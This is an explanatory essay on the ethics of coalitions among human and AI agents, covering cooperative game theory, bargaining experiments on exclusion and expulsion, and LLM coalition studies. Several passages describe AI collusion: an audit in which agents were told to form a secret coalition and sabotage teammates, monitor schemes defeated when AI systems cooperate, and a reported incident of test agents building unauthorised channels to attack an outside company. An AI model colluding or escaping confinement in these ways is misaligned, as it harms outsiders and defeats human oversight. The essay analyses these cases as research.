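# The ethics of coalitions among self-interested agents, human and artificial

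## What a coalition is and whom it can harm

A coalition is a set of agents who coordinate their actions. Parties that govern together, states in a military alliance, workers who bargain as a union and firms that fix a price all form coalitions. Game theorists, who study mathematically how people make decisions whose results depend on what others do, have worked on coalitions since the 1940s. Moral philosophers ask what the members may do for one another and what they owe everyone else.

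People join coalitions because they expect to gain, and often they do. The moral concern is mainly about harm to outsiders. An outsider is anyone who is affected by a coalition but does not belong to it, such as a worker outside a union or a customer who pays a price that sellers have agreed to fix. Some outsiders would have liked to join, while others had no part in the dealings and may not know the coalition exists.

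The agents can be people, firms, states or computer programs. An LLM agent is a large language model (a system trained on text to produce text) that takes actions through tools or messages to pursue a goal someone has given it. It usually acts for a principal, the person or organisation it buys, bargains or writes code for. Human agents have principals too, as a lawyer has clients. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) expected that machines would often act for particular humans while affecting others, so the old questions about agents and outsiders are pressing for software too.

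Some coalitions are held together by an agreement that a court will enforce, while others last only as long as each member has their own reasons to cooperate. Members of an illegal price ring, for example, cannot sue a partner who undercuts them. Game theory is divided in the same way. Serrano (2007) explains in *Cooperative Games* that in the non-cooperative branch, players can make only self-enforcing agreements, and the theorist has to specify who moves when and who knows what. Those details can change the predictions a good deal. In the cooperative branch, the theorist assumes that coalitions can form, takes what each could earn as given, and asks how the members will or should divide the proceeds.

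### Three engineers and a client

Cooperative game theorists describe a situation by its characteristic function, a rule v(S) that gives the total payoff a coalition S can secure, whatever the others do. Suppose a client will pay nothing for the work of one of three engineers, A, B and C, but 90 for any two and 100 for all three. Each coalition's value is what the client will pay it, so the grand coalition, which contains every player, has a value of 100. The members of a coalition can divide its payment as they like.

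Working as three is efficient, because together they earn 100, the most they can, while a pair working without the third earns only 90. But efficiency doesn't determine how they divide the 100, since a split of 98, 1 and 1 is as efficient as an equal one.

In his 1953 doctoral dissertation, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the total. Each engineer receives the average amount by which their arrival raises the total, taken over every order in which the engineers could join one at a time. The first to arrive adds 0, the second adds 90 and the third adds 10. Each engineer comes first in two of the six possible orders, second in two and third in two, so they all contribute equally on average and each receives (0 + 90 + 10)/3, or about 33.3. Serrano treats this share, called the Shapley value, as a good normative answer, on the principle that those who contribute more to their groups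 should receive more.

Now suppose A and B talk in private. The equal split gives them 66.7 between them, but without C they can earn 90 and take 45 each. Game theorists test for this kind of temptation with the core, the set of divisions of the grand coalition's payoff that no smaller coalition could improve on for its own members. To be in the core, a division must give every pair of engineers at least 90 together. Adding up the conditions for the three pairs counts each engineer twice, so twice the total must be at least 270, and the total at least 135. The engineers have only 100, so no division meets all three conditions and the core is empty.

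The pair is no more stable. If A and B take 45 each, C can offer A 50 to change partners and keep 40. B, who now has nothing, can then offer C 45, and the bidding can continue indefinitely. In *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, the economist Ray considers whether the core excludes too many divisions by counting breakaway groups that would themselves fall apart. He counts only groups whose own division withstands any further breakaway from within, and proves that the core stays the same. A and B meet this requirement because neither earns anything alone, but C's offer can still split them. Once such outside offers count, the outcome depends on how far ahead the agents look, which Ray takes as a reason to turn to explicit models of bargaining. Majority voting has the same structure. If any two of three voters can award themselves a prize, then however it is divided, some two of them could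 do better.

The instability depends on the value of a pair. If that value were 60 instead of 90 and nothing else changed, the equal split would hold, because any two engineers already have 66.7 together and would lose by leaving.

| | Pairs worth 90 | Pairs worth 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three together earn | 100 | 100 |
| Shapley value for each engineer | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| What two engineers hold under the equal split | 66.7 | 66.7 |
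| What the same two could earn alone | 90 | 60 |
| Total needed to keep every pair from leaving | 135 | 90 |
| Core | empty | every division that gives nobody more than 40 |

Ray's general condition for three players who earn nothing alone is that the three together must earn at least one and a half times what a pair can earn. If the three have 100 to share, the condition holds only when a pair can earn no more than about 66.7.

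Efficiency, stability and fairness are therefore three different properties. The equal split is efficient and, by Shapley's standard, fair in both games, but it is stable in only one. A stable division can also be unfair. When pairs are worth 60, the core includes a division of 40, 40 and 20, even though the engineers are interchangeable. Ray gives a harsher example. Suppose 101 people each own a right glove, 100 people each own a left glove, and a matched pair is worth 1. The core contains only one division, in which every left-glove owner gets 1 and every right-glove owner gets nothing, because one spare right glove is enough to let the left-glove owners play the right-glove owners off against each other. If every coalition, including any that broke away, had to share as equally as stability allowed, the spare glove would have little effect, with left-glove owners earning 0.5 each and right-glove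 owners about 0.495.

### Exclusion, cost and exploitation

When A and B take 45 each and leave C at home, C suffers exclusion, which means that a coalition has kept out a willing agent and denied it a share of the gains. C is no poorer than if nobody had worked, so C's complaint rests on a comparison with a division in which C had a share. Its force depends on why A and B refused. The refusal also wastes money in this game, because all three would be better off if A and B took 49 each and C took 2. A and B might still refuse, because once C joins the negotiations, C can start bidding for one of them.

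A coalition can also leave outsiders worse off. The characteristic function does not represent this harm. Serrano explicitly assumes that outsiders cannot stop a coalition from getting its payoff, and he sets aside effects between coalitions. Theorists who want to include such effects use a partition function, in which a coalition's payoff depends on how everyone else is grouped. Ray objects to the usual alternative, which credits a coalition only with what it could secure if everyone else tried to hurt it. If two firms each choose how much to produce, then under weak assumptions either could flood the market and drive the other's profit to zero. This method therefore implies that a firm must accept any agreement that leaves it with a profit above zero. But no firm would agree to less than it could earn by ending negotiations and competing as usual.

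The calculation leaves out anyone who is not a player. Suppose A, B and C are the only engineers in the region, and the client pays 100 only because none of them will undercut the others. The grand coalition is then a cartel, a coalition of competitors that restrains competition. Game theorists would still call it "efficient", because their definition covers the three engineers but not the client.

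Exploitation, or taking unfair advantage of someone, differs from both of these wrongs because the exploited party may gain. In the division of 49, 49 and 2, C adds 10 to what the pair could earn and receives 2, which C accepts because the alternative is nothing. The bargain is wrong under some theories of exploitation and acceptable under others. C is also now a member of the coalition, so a rule that protected only outsiders would not protect C.

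These wrongs take different forms depending on whether anyone wanted the agents to cooperate. In a team with a shared goal, the principal wants the grand coalition, which includes every agent, but a smaller coalition can form inside it. Its members can keep information or good tasks from their teammates, which worsens the joint result and so harms the principal. *Colosseum* (2026), an audit of collusion in cooperative multi-agent systems, includes an explicit version. In its aggressive condition, the experimenters told some agents that they belonged to a secret coalition and should keep its tasks from the others, while steering them towards choices likely to fail or clash. If a teammate follows such advice in good faith, the coalition harms that teammate for its own gain and also exploits the teammate's trust.

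Among competitors, a principal's wishes can conflict with the public interest. Each seller's owner might welcome a grand coalition of sellers, but customers need the sellers to keep competing. Dafoe and colleagues point out that competition can reward effort, bring private information into the open and put resources to good use. This is why societies forbid some kinds of cooperation. Students, for example, may pool their answers in a study group but not in an examination. Exclusion here may mean refusing to deal with a newcomer, and exploitation may mean that buyers who have joined forces offer a small supplier terms only just better than no sale.

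### What counts as collusion

Dafoe and colleagues list exclusion and collusion among the possible downsides of making agents better at cooperating. Cooperative skill by definition helps those who cooperate, but it may harm outsiders. For example, reputation systems on hidden websites let criminals trust one another, and rent-seeking groups work together to move wealth from society to themselves without producing more of it. Collusion, on this account, is typically cooperation that undermines socially useful competition, as when bidders rig an auction.

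In the same paper, Dafoe and colleagues defend cooperative skill with the hypothesis that large and widely shared increases in it tend to improve welfare overall. They argue that the main effect is the benefit to those who cooperate, and that harm from exclusion is a second-order effect. Gains in coercive skill, by contrast, tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train stay about level. Larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, also seem to have done better than small parasitic ones. Dafoe and colleagues concede that the first argument depends on the social context, and the example of the engineers shows one of its limits. All three engineers are equally able to strike a deal, and cooperation raises their total from 0 to 90, but C still gets nothing. The increase in the total doesn't answer C's complaint.

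*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition, in which AI collusion is any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. It distinguishes collusion from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Markets are its standard case, but the definition also covers agents whose interests already agree. Several schemes for making AI safe have one system check or attack another, and these work only if the two do not cooperate. If they do cooperate, they have not had to overcome any temptation to compete, because they already share the same wrong goal.

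Hammond and colleagues also say that no universal definition exists, and the disagreement is over conditions that decide real cases, such as secrecy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) both define collusion as secret coordination against the rules or intentions of a system's designer, to the benefit of the colluders and at the expense of others. Yet both allow the coordination to be tacit, arising from imitation or shared incentives without any messages. Such coordination seems secret only in that the designer hasn't noticed it. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) offers a general formal definition that leaves secrecy out, because the harm occurs whether or not the agents hide. This seems right, since a cartel that fixes prices openly costs its customers as much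 as one that does so in secret. Secrecy is better treated as evidence of collusion, because innocent teamwork and collusion can look alike from outside. On *Colosseum*'s scale for judging agents' messages, for example, a score of 2 out of 5 means mild coordination "that could be normal cooperation".

Intention is harder to set aside. Hammond and colleagues doubt that a simple trading algorithm can be said to intend to collude, and the legal paper *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) raises the same doubt about agentic AI in general. Foxabbott and colleagues therefore define collusion by its results. One set of policies is weakly collusive relative to another if at least two colluders each do better under it and every victim does worse. It is strongly collusive if, in addition, both sets are Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could gain by changing only its own policy.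 *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) uses the weak definition in experiments on language models.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, reply that saying an agent does better reintroduces intention, because it requires crediting the agent with a utility function, and language models may not have a coherent one. The objection is weaker where an experimenter or owner measures how well the agent does. For example, an owner can read a pricing program's profit from an account without any view about what the program wants.

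Their objection about victims is stronger. The formal definition requires the victims to be players in the game, with roles fixed in advance. Rose and colleagues cite a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents, confined to isolated test environments, built unauthorised channels between themselves and coordinated attacks on the company Hugging Face. The attacks harmed none of the agents, and the injured party was outside the game, like the engineers' client. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) uses the word most broadly, applying it whenever autonomous agents cooperate "in an undesired manner", and mentions no victim. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* accepts society at large as the injured party.

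A further difficulty with a definition by results is that it does not specify a baseline for measuring gains and losses, and the choice of baseline is a moral question. If engineers A and B take 45 each, they collude relative to the equal split, because both gain and C falls from 33.3 to 0, but the same deal harms no one relative to a world in which nobody works together.

Rose and colleagues would add a condition that other definitions omit: the agents must communicate, and the communication must lead to the harmful act. Ideally, one would show that the act would not have happened without the messages, but that requires rerunning events, so in practice they accept a correlation. They also count watching another agent's past actions as communication, which makes the condition less restrictive than it seems. Two pricing programs that only follow each other's prices could meet it.

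Secrecy, intention and communication affect how much blame a coalition deserves and how likely it is to be detected, but they do not determine whether it wrongs outsiders. Neither does a designer's disapproval. If two sales agents jointly refuse an order to deceive customers, they cooperate against their operator's wishes, and the customers are better off. The word "collusion" is most useful for cooperation that is undesirable because of its effects on others, whoever they are.

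## Why a willing partner is left out

Engineers A and B earn 90 together without C, while all three would earn 100. If they had to share equally, A and B would have a reason to exclude C, because adding C raises the total but lowers each person's share. If shares can differ, however, A and B could offer C less than 10 and both earn more than they would without C. It is therefore puzzling that agents who care only about their own earnings so often fail to make this kind of deal.

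### Coalitions just large enough to win

The political scientist William Riker gave an early answer for politics in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). He considered zero-sum games, in which whatever some players gain the others lose, and assumed that the players are rational, have perfect information and can pay one another for support. Under those conditions, he argued, only minimum winning coalitions form. He extended this to real politics with his size principle, that people build coalitions only as large as they think they need to win. The winners take their gains from the losers, so an unnecessary member leaves more people to share the gains and fewer to take them from.

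Suppose five parties hold 40, 26, 25, 5 and 4 of the 100 seats in a parliament, and that partners in government share power in proportion to their seats. The party with 26 seats would have 39% of the power in government with the largest party, but 51% with the party that has 25. The party with 25 seats would likewise get 49% instead of 38%. These two therefore govern together with a majority of 51 seats. The largest party would gladly have joined either of them, but it stays in opposition because its size would have reduced its partner's share of power.

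Critics doubted that coalitions would stay so small. Eric Browne pointed out in 1971 that party leaders cannot rely on all their members to vote together, so they may want some votes to spare. A government with 51 of 100 seats loses its majority if one member defects. Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1974 that some forces push winning coalitions towards the minimum size but cannot keep them there.

The size principle also assumes a fixed prize. In a zero-sum game, leaving someone out wastes nothing, because the total is the same whoever wins. Riker's argument therefore explains why a majority doesn't share with a minority, but not why A and B would give up 10.

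### What a proposer has to pay

Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, calculate how large a share a proposer must offer a partner to win their vote. In the three-person version of their model, legislators divide a dollar by majority rule. One of them, chosen at random, proposes a division, and all three vote on it. If at least two vote in favour, the proposal passes and the game ends. Otherwise there is another random draw. A dollar received one round later is worth only d now, where d, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1.

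The cost of a legislator's vote depends on what they can expect if the proposal fails. Before any draw, the three legislators are in identical positions. If they also behave the same way in every round, whatever happened earlier, and the next proposal passes, each can expect a third of the dollar on average. A third of a dollar one round from now is worth d/3 today, so a legislator who cares only about money will vote for any proposal that gives them at least d/3. The proposer needs only one vote besides their own, so their best proposal gives d/3 to one partner and nothing to the other, and the proposer keeps 1 − d/3.

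Each legislator has a one-in-three chance of proposing and keeping 1 − d/3, a one-in-three chance of being the partner and receiving d/3, and a one-in-three chance of getting nothing. The average is (1 − d/3 + d/3 + 0)/3, or one third, which matches the expectation used to derive these shares.

If d is 0.9, the proposer keeps 70 cents, the partner gets 30 and the third legislator gets nothing. In a legislature with an odd number n of members, the proposer gives d/n to each of (n − 1)/2 members for their votes and keeps 1 − d(n − 1)/(2n). With 101 members and the same discount factor, the proposer keeps about 55 cents, fifty partners get less than a cent each, and the other fifty members get nothing.

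The legislator who gets nothing would have accepted the same share as the partner, but the proposer didn't need another vote. If the rules required all three to agree, each of the other two legislators could demand d/3, and the division would be 40, 30 and 30. So in this model the voting rule causes the exclusion, which would occur even if no legislator disliked another.

The model has two limits as a guide to real legislatures. First, studies cited in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* find that parties in coalition governments receive ministries roughly in proportion to the votes they contribute, without the large bonus for the proposer that the model implies. This pattern, known as Gamson's law, describes only the division among partners, so it is compatible with leaving other parties out. Second, the derivation assumes a closed rule,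 under which legislators can only accept or reject a proposal. Under an open rule they can amend it first, so a proposer may want to satisfy more of them to discourage amendments. Baron and Ferejohn expected this to make the division more equal but cause some delay. Britz and Gersbach reanalysed the open rule in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* (2026) and found longer delays and less equal divisions than the original paper had predicted.

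### Fear of a refused offer

The dollar in these models is still a fixed prize. When another partner would enlarge the total, the proposer has to compare the amount that partner would add with the share they would require. A purely self-interested partner should accept a very small share if the alternative is nothing, but real people often refuse small offers. Economists study such refusals in the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything.

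Okada and Riedl (1999), in *Inefficiency and Social Exclusion in a Coalition Formation Game*, used a three-person game in which the proposer could try to form either a grand coalition of all three or a pair. The grand coalition always had the highest value, and forming a pair instead lost between 6.7% and 30% of that value, depending on the treatment. The person left out of a pair always received zero.

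A large majority of proposers chose a two-person coalition over the grand coalition, which had a larger sum to divide. If everyone cared only about money and expected the same of others, the proposer would choose the grand coalition, offer the other two almost nothing and keep nearly all of the larger sum, which would be efficient but very unequal. Okada and Riedl explain the proposers' actual choice by a combination of selfish proposers and responders who punish unfair offers at their own expense. Proposers expected this punishment and preferred paying a decent share to one person over paying it to two.

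In the engineers' example, suppose A is the proposer and believes that B and C will each refuse anything below 30. A keeps 60 by pairing with B, but only 40 in the grand coalition. In general, if each partner's minimum is r, A keeps 90 − r in a pair and 100 − 2r in the grand coalition. Adding C raises the total by 10, so A gains from including C only when r is below 10.

Between one sixth and almost one third of Okada and Riedl's participants were left out of the coalition. A pair leaves out one person in three, so these figures mean that between half and almost all of the groups formed pairs. The proposers' choices wasted between 5% and 20% of the available money. In the journal version, Riedl and Okada (2005) specify that pairs dominated when their values were relatively high, which is when the third person adds least. Okada and Riedl's *When Culture does not matter* compared participants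 in Austria and Japan and found no significant difference in behaviour.

Other evidence supports the idea that partners who can each block a deal have to be offered more. In the three-person games of *Ultimatum Game Experiments*, proposers offered nearly equal shares when both responders had to accept. Responders accepted lower offers when the proposer lost out only if both refused.

Refusing an insulting offer defends fairness and protects the people to whom proposers make offers. But if this explanation is right, it also harms C, because it raises the cost of making an offer to one more person. A leaves C out even if C would have settled for 5, because A cannot know this in advance. C also cannot count on B to object. When other experimenters varied how much an inactive third player received if a responder refused, the responders paid little attention to that amount.

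An ultimatum game ends with the first refusal, but most bargaining continues. Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2021), in *Equal division among the few*, therefore let the players make counter-offers. Three players could share 300 points, or two could share 260 and leave the third with nothing. As in the engineers' game, the core is empty. If someone refused a proposal, one of the other two players became the new proposer. Each player took part in 20 rounds, with a new group for each round.

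In the first round, more groups agreed on a three-way division than on a pair. Pairs were ahead by the second round, and their share kept rising as players gained experience. Over the whole experiment, 78% of agreements in this version were between two players. Funaki and colleagues also ran a version in which every player got an extra 100 points regardless of the outcome, so the outsider ended with 100. The two games are equivalent in standard theory, but the share of pairs rose to about 95%. The experimenters suggest that players felt less guilty about leaving out someone who would still have something. If they are right, a safety net for outsiders can make exclusion more common as well as less harmful.

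Responders contributed to these results. They refused 38% of opening offers to all three players in the first version and 65% in the second, compared with 22% and 17% of opening offers to a pair. Equal division was the most common arrangement in coalitions of both sizes, so stingy offers probably don't fully explain the refusals. A player who turned down an equal third, worth 100 points, could hope for 130, half of a pair's 260. After refusing, that player had an even chance of proposing next and, failing that, perhaps an even chance of being chosen as the next proposer's partner. If later proposers always formed equal pairs, refusing was worth 97.5 points on average, almost as much as the certain 100. Some of the people who got nothing may therefore have rejected a three-way deal themselves, hoping to be in a pair.

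### Finding the weak partner

A proposer who needs only one more vote will want the cheapest, which can be hard to identify. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the partner who looks strong is weak. Alice, Bob and Carol have three rounds to divide a dollar by majority vote. They propose in that order, and delay costs nothing. Suppose that if every proposal fails, Alice gets 20 cents, Bob 30 and Carol 40. Carol looks strong because she gets the most if talks fail and she makes the last proposal.

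The reasoning works backwards from the third round, in which Carol would buy Alice's vote for 20 cents, because Bob's costs 30, and keep 80. In the second round, Bob can also buy Alice's vote for 20 cents, while Carol's would cost 80, the amount she expects to keep in the third. Carol's strong position in the third round leads Bob to exclude her and leave her with nothing. This gives her no reason to wait for the second round, so in the first Alice can propose to keep the whole dollar and still get Carol's vote. Apart from one borderline case, the result is the same whatever the fallback payments are.

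Agranov and colleagues had students play such games with one, two or three rounds. Some students were from the University of California, Irvine, and others were from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), whose students score higher on mathematics tests. The researchers counted a player as included if the offer gave that player at least 5% of the prize. They called an offer egalitarian if the included players' shares differed by no more than 5% of the prize.

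| Offers by Caltech students | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Included only one partner | 86% | about the same | 77% |
| Of these, went to the stronger partner | none | 12% | 25% |
| Egalitarian, among offers to the weak partner alone | 9% | 7% | 62% |
| Proposer's average share in those offers | 77% | 69% | just over 50% |

In the simplest game, proposers chose the weaker partner and took full advantage, so they seem to have been willing to exploit a weak position. As the game became more complex, they made more mistakes about who was weak and also demanded less. At Irvine, this change appeared at a lower level of complexity. In two-round games, nearly two thirds of offers to a single partner went to the one who was stronger in theory but had the smaller fallback payment. In three-round games with a known order of proposers, up to 90% of offers to the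 weak partner alone were egalitarian.

The way people voted explains much of this change. In the simple games, voters showed no sign of caring about fairness and considered only their own share. When the games became too complicated for them to tell how strong they were, they began to vote against unequal proposals. Proposers could then do nearly as well as possible for themselves by offering the weak partner about half. Philosophers use a similar uncertainty in the veil of ignorance, where not knowing their own place in society is meant to lead people to choose fair rules, but in these games it only changed which offers would pass.

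The word "egalitarian" can mislead, because it could describe an offer that treats two players equally and ignores the third. In the three-round games at Caltech, 77% of proposals still left one player with less than 5%. Two thirds of the remaining 23% were egalitarian, so only about 15% of all proposals gave the three players roughly equal shares. Fear of refusal made proposers more generous to the partner they needed, but under majority rule it gave them little reason to include the third player.

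A strong bargaining position can even get a player excluded. In a 2018 experiment by Miller, Montero and Vanberg, which Agranov and colleagues review, proposers were more likely to leave out the player who would receive most if the talks failed. Like the largest party in Riker's parliament, that player has a better claim than the others and so must be offered more to join.

### Language models choosing teams

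*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studied how LLM agents sort themselves into groups. It modelled the problem as a hedonic game, in which each agent ranks only the groups it might belong to. Two of the six agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B. These were all early 2024 versions, well behind the systems of late 2026. The researchers tested each agent on mathematics, factual knowledge and logic, and scored each skill from 0 to 1.

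A formula then assigned a value to every possible coalition. It averaged the members' highest scores in each of the three skills and subtracted a coordination penalty of 0.15 × k^1.3, where k is the number of members. Because the exponent is greater than 1, the penalty grows faster than the membership. Members split the value equally, so they did not bargain over shares.

In each episode, the agents received a question and started out divided into groups. In every round, each agent considered whether to stay or move, but only one could move. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move or after 30 rounds. The researchers called the outcome Nash-stable if no agent, when asked, preferred to join another group or work alone. They ran 2,400 episodes, 400 in each of six conditions.

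The conditions differed mainly in how the agents reached their decisions. The researchers' own method, Coalition-of-Thought, prompts an agent to follow five steps: list the members' abilities in its present group and in the alternative, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate how well each group would perform, consider the effort of coordinating, and state a preference. With this method, 73.2% of episodes ended in a stable division, compared with 58.4% when agents were prompted only to reason step by step, 41.8% when they were prompted to state a preference directly, and 28.3% with random assignment. The share of questions answered correctly also rose, from 72% with the direct prompt to 81% with the five steps.

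Guo and colleagues attribute the gain in stability mostly to consistency. When they repeated a query, agents gave the same answer 86% of the time with the five-step prompt and 64% with the direct question. An agent that always prefers the same group will stay in it, even if the preference is mistaken. Stability fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

These results provide very little evidence about agents left out, because group members could not refuse an agent that wanted to join. A willing partner could be left out only if the episode ran out of time. Stability also depends on the agents' stated preferences, which seem not to have matched their payoffs. By the researchers' formula, each of the six agents would earn between 0.51 and 0.57 alone and less than 0.20 in any pair. If they had followed the formula, all six would have worked alone, but the average group had 2.1 members.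 A division into groups can therefore count as stable even when its members would be better off elsewhere.

An example in the paper's appendix is more informative than the experiment. A strong agent, H, would earn 0.85 alone, and a weak agent, L, would earn 0.25. Together they would get about 0.32 each. L wants to join H, but H wants to leave once L arrives, so no division is Nash-stable. Guo and colleagues also define a weaker standard, individual stability, which lets the members of a group refuse a newcomer who would make them worse off. Under that standard, the two agents working apart are stable because H can refuse L. An operator who sees only that a set of agents has settled down therefore cannot tell whether they have all found a good place or some are being kept out. To find out, an experimenter would have to give members the power to refuse newcomers and record whom they turned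 away.

### Reasons for leaving someone out

H's refusal also seems reasonable, because L would gain less than 0.07 by joining, H would lose more than 0.5, and the two would produce less together than apart. The defence of exclusion has three parts and begins with cases like this.

One reason a willing partner may be left out is that people are free to choose their partners. They may decide whom to marry, start a business with or invite to play in a band, and they usually owe no explanation to those they didn't choose. If A and B prefer to work without C, they take nothing that C already had, and C remains free to work with someone else. A duty to accept every willing partner would make cooperation less attractive and take away people's control over their own projects.

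The argument that agents are free to choose their partners is strongest when outsiders have alternatives and the coalition has no power over them. It is much weaker in a legislature. The third legislator in the Baron and Ferejohn model has no other dollar to divide, and the majority's decision binds that legislator's constituents. When agents act for someone else, the freedom to choose partners belongs to whoever they act for. If a company assigns three agents to a joint task, two of them cannot justify ignoring the third by appealing to their own liberty, because the company has already decided who is on the team. People can also use a right to choose badly, as when they refuse a partner only because of the group that partner belongs to.

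Willing partners are also left out because larger groups need more meetings and messages, and more people can hold up a decision. Funaki and colleagues explain the pairs in their experiment by assuming that an agreement among three costs more to negotiate than one between two. In the first version of the experiment, the third player adds 40 points, so with a negotiating cost of 40 or more, no three-way deal could make everyone better off than an equal split between two would. But the players were not charged for negotiating, so the assumed cost has to represent whatever made three-way deals difficult, including refusals by players who hoped for a place in a pair.

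This defence depends on whether the newcomer lowers the total, or raises it and lowers only the insiders' shares. When the newcomer lowers the total, as L does, exclusion saves resources that the members could in principle share with the outsider. In Okada and Riedl's experiment, the third person always added value by design, so a proposer who justified exclusion by the cost of a larger group would have been presenting their own loss as a loss to everyone.

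The remaining argument is that a group must be able to keep out people who take the benefits of cooperation without contributing. It is the easiest of the three to test, because experimenters can give some groups the power to expel members and compare them with groups that lack it.

### Expelling free riders

Experimenters study free riding with public-goods games. *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment* (Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger, 2019) uses a version in which each of five players receives 10 tokens a round and decides how many to contribute to a common project. Each token contributed pays 0.4 to every player, so the group gains 2 but the contributor gets back only 0.4. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing. If all five contribute everything, each ends the round with 20. If four contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the four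 get 16 each and the free rider gets 26.

Without some way to discipline players, contributions in such games usually start at a moderate level and decline. Before each five-round phase, Dannenberg and colleagues let groups decide by majority vote whether to play a version with expulsion. In that version, after every round except the last, players saw everyone's contribution, without names, and could each vote to expel one person. Anyone who received votes from more than half of the other players was expelled for the rest of the phase. Expelled players still received their 10 tokens every round, but they could neither contribute to the project nor benefit from it. The researchers compare this to a community that can withdraw social benefits but not a person's livelihood.

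A significant share of groups chose to have the power to expel members, even when it reduced everyone's endowment from 10 tokens to 8, and support grew over time. Contributions were significantly higher in groups that had this power, partly because low contributors were gone, but high contributors also kept up their contributions better. It made little difference whether a group had chosen the rule or the experimenters had imposed it.

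In these games, the threat of expulsion matters more than the expulsion itself. When four full contributors expel a player who gives nothing, each of the four still gets 16, because the return on their own contributions doesn't change. The free rider drops from 26 to 10, and the group's total falls from 90 to 74. Expelling someone who had contributed a little would immediately leave the others slightly worse off. Expelling a free rider therefore benefits the remaining members only if it changes later behaviour, by deterring others or by reassuring people that their efforts will not go to someone who makes none.

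Whether expulsion is justified depends partly on what happens to the people expelled. Charness and Yang (2008), in *Endogenous Group Formation and Public Goods Provision*, discuss an earlier experiment by Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman in which expulsion was irreversible. Those who remained contributed a great deal, but the groups expelled more and more people over time, and the gains from cooperation shrank as membership fell. People who are permanently expelled also have no reason to improve.

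In their experiment, Charness and Yang let expelled players join a group again. They divided nine players into three groups of three. After every three periods, the players saw one another's average contributions and could leave their group, expel a member by majority vote, or merge with other groups and with players who were on their own. A merger needed the support of at least 60% of the members on each side. Contributions were high, and about a third of all participants became good contributors after a poor start. A rule of permanent expulsion could have excluded many of them.

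The experiment also shows that the groups depended on the threat of expulsion. Contributions fell dramatically after the last vote, when nobody could be expelled any longer. Groups welcomed new members more readily when they stood to gain from them. In one treatment, each additional member made contributions more valuable, and large, stable groups formed. In another, that benefit stopped at four members, and groups were smaller and less stable.

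So the evidence supports letting groups expel free riders, especially when the expulsion is temporary and people know what will trigger it. It offers less support for how real groups use that power. The laboratory players knew little about one another except how much each had contributed, so they had few other grounds for a vote. Citizens of ancient Athens could banish a man for ten years because he had become too powerful, and organisations today often ostracise whistleblowers, who may have done more for the public than any of their colleagues. Dannenberg and colleagues quote the rules of two political parties. The German Greens can exclude a member who wilfully breaks the party's statute or substantially violates its principles and thereby does it serious harm, while the European People's Party can exclude a member without disclosing its reasons. Some groups also face outside limits, such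 as unions, which typically may not deny a worker the improved conditions they have negotiated.

The free-rider defence applies to people who have failed to contribute. C has not, and neither had the participants whom Okada and Riedl's proposers left with nothing. A and B may still worry that C, whom they hardly know, will be lazy. But if they can see how much C does and can end the arrangement later, that worry is a reason to take C on for a trial period. They would lose much less from a trial than the 10 they lose by refusing.

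## Choosing partners by group identity

Agents who doubt a potential partner could settle their doubts by watching the partner work. Many groups instead choose members by nationality, faith or school, or, among machines, by model or source code. They exclude anyone who doesn't share the chosen trait, however much that person or machine would have contributed.

### Groups built on almost nothing

The social psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to know how little people need to have in common before they favour one another. In experiments published in the early 1970s, he divided participants into groups on trivial grounds, such as a preference for the paintings of Klee or Kandinsky. Psychologists call these minimal groups. Each participant then split rewards between two other people, knowing little except which group each belonged to. Participants tended to favour the member of their own group,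 although they kept none of the reward themselves.

*Discrimination via Exclusion* (Chakravarty and Fonseca, 2016) tested whether people would favour their own group with their own money, not just with someone else's. Students chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, then talked in a chat room with others who shared their taste while they tried to identify two more paintings. Next they played a contribution game in groups of six, usually with three students who preferred Klee and three who preferred Kandinsky. In each of 20 rounds, every player had 20 tokens to keep, put in a public account that paid all six players, or put in a club account that paid only the three members of their own group.

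In one version, a public token paid 0.4 to each of the six players, or 2.4 in total, while a club token paid 0.4 to each of the three members of the contributor's group, or 1.2 in total. The contributor and the other two group members therefore earned the same from either account, and the three outsiders earned money only from the public one. Players still put more than a third of their contributions into the club account.

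| Average per round | Public account only | Club pays 0.4 each | Club pays 0.8 each | Club pays 0.8 each, no painting groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens to the public account | 7.65 | 5.30 | 2.40 | 4.32 |
| Tokens to the club account | none | 2.85 | 9.09 | 6.43 |
| Earnings | 30.7 | 28.0 | 36.1 | 35.1 |

Those 2.85 tokens may not show how much people will give up to shut strangers out. Some players may have just spread their tokens over the available accounts, and Chakravarty and Fonseca did not run this version without the painting groups, which would have tested this. The last two columns allow a fairer comparison. Both accounts now produced 2.4 per token, and a selfish player had a reason to prefer the club, which returned 0.8 to the contributor instead of 0.4. Players with no group identity, who shared a club with two people picked at random, also preferred the club. Compared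 with them, players with an identity gave the club about 2.7 tokens more and the public account 1.9 fewer. These differences are the best estimate of the effect of identity, though they come from only five groups of six people in one condition and six such groups in the other.

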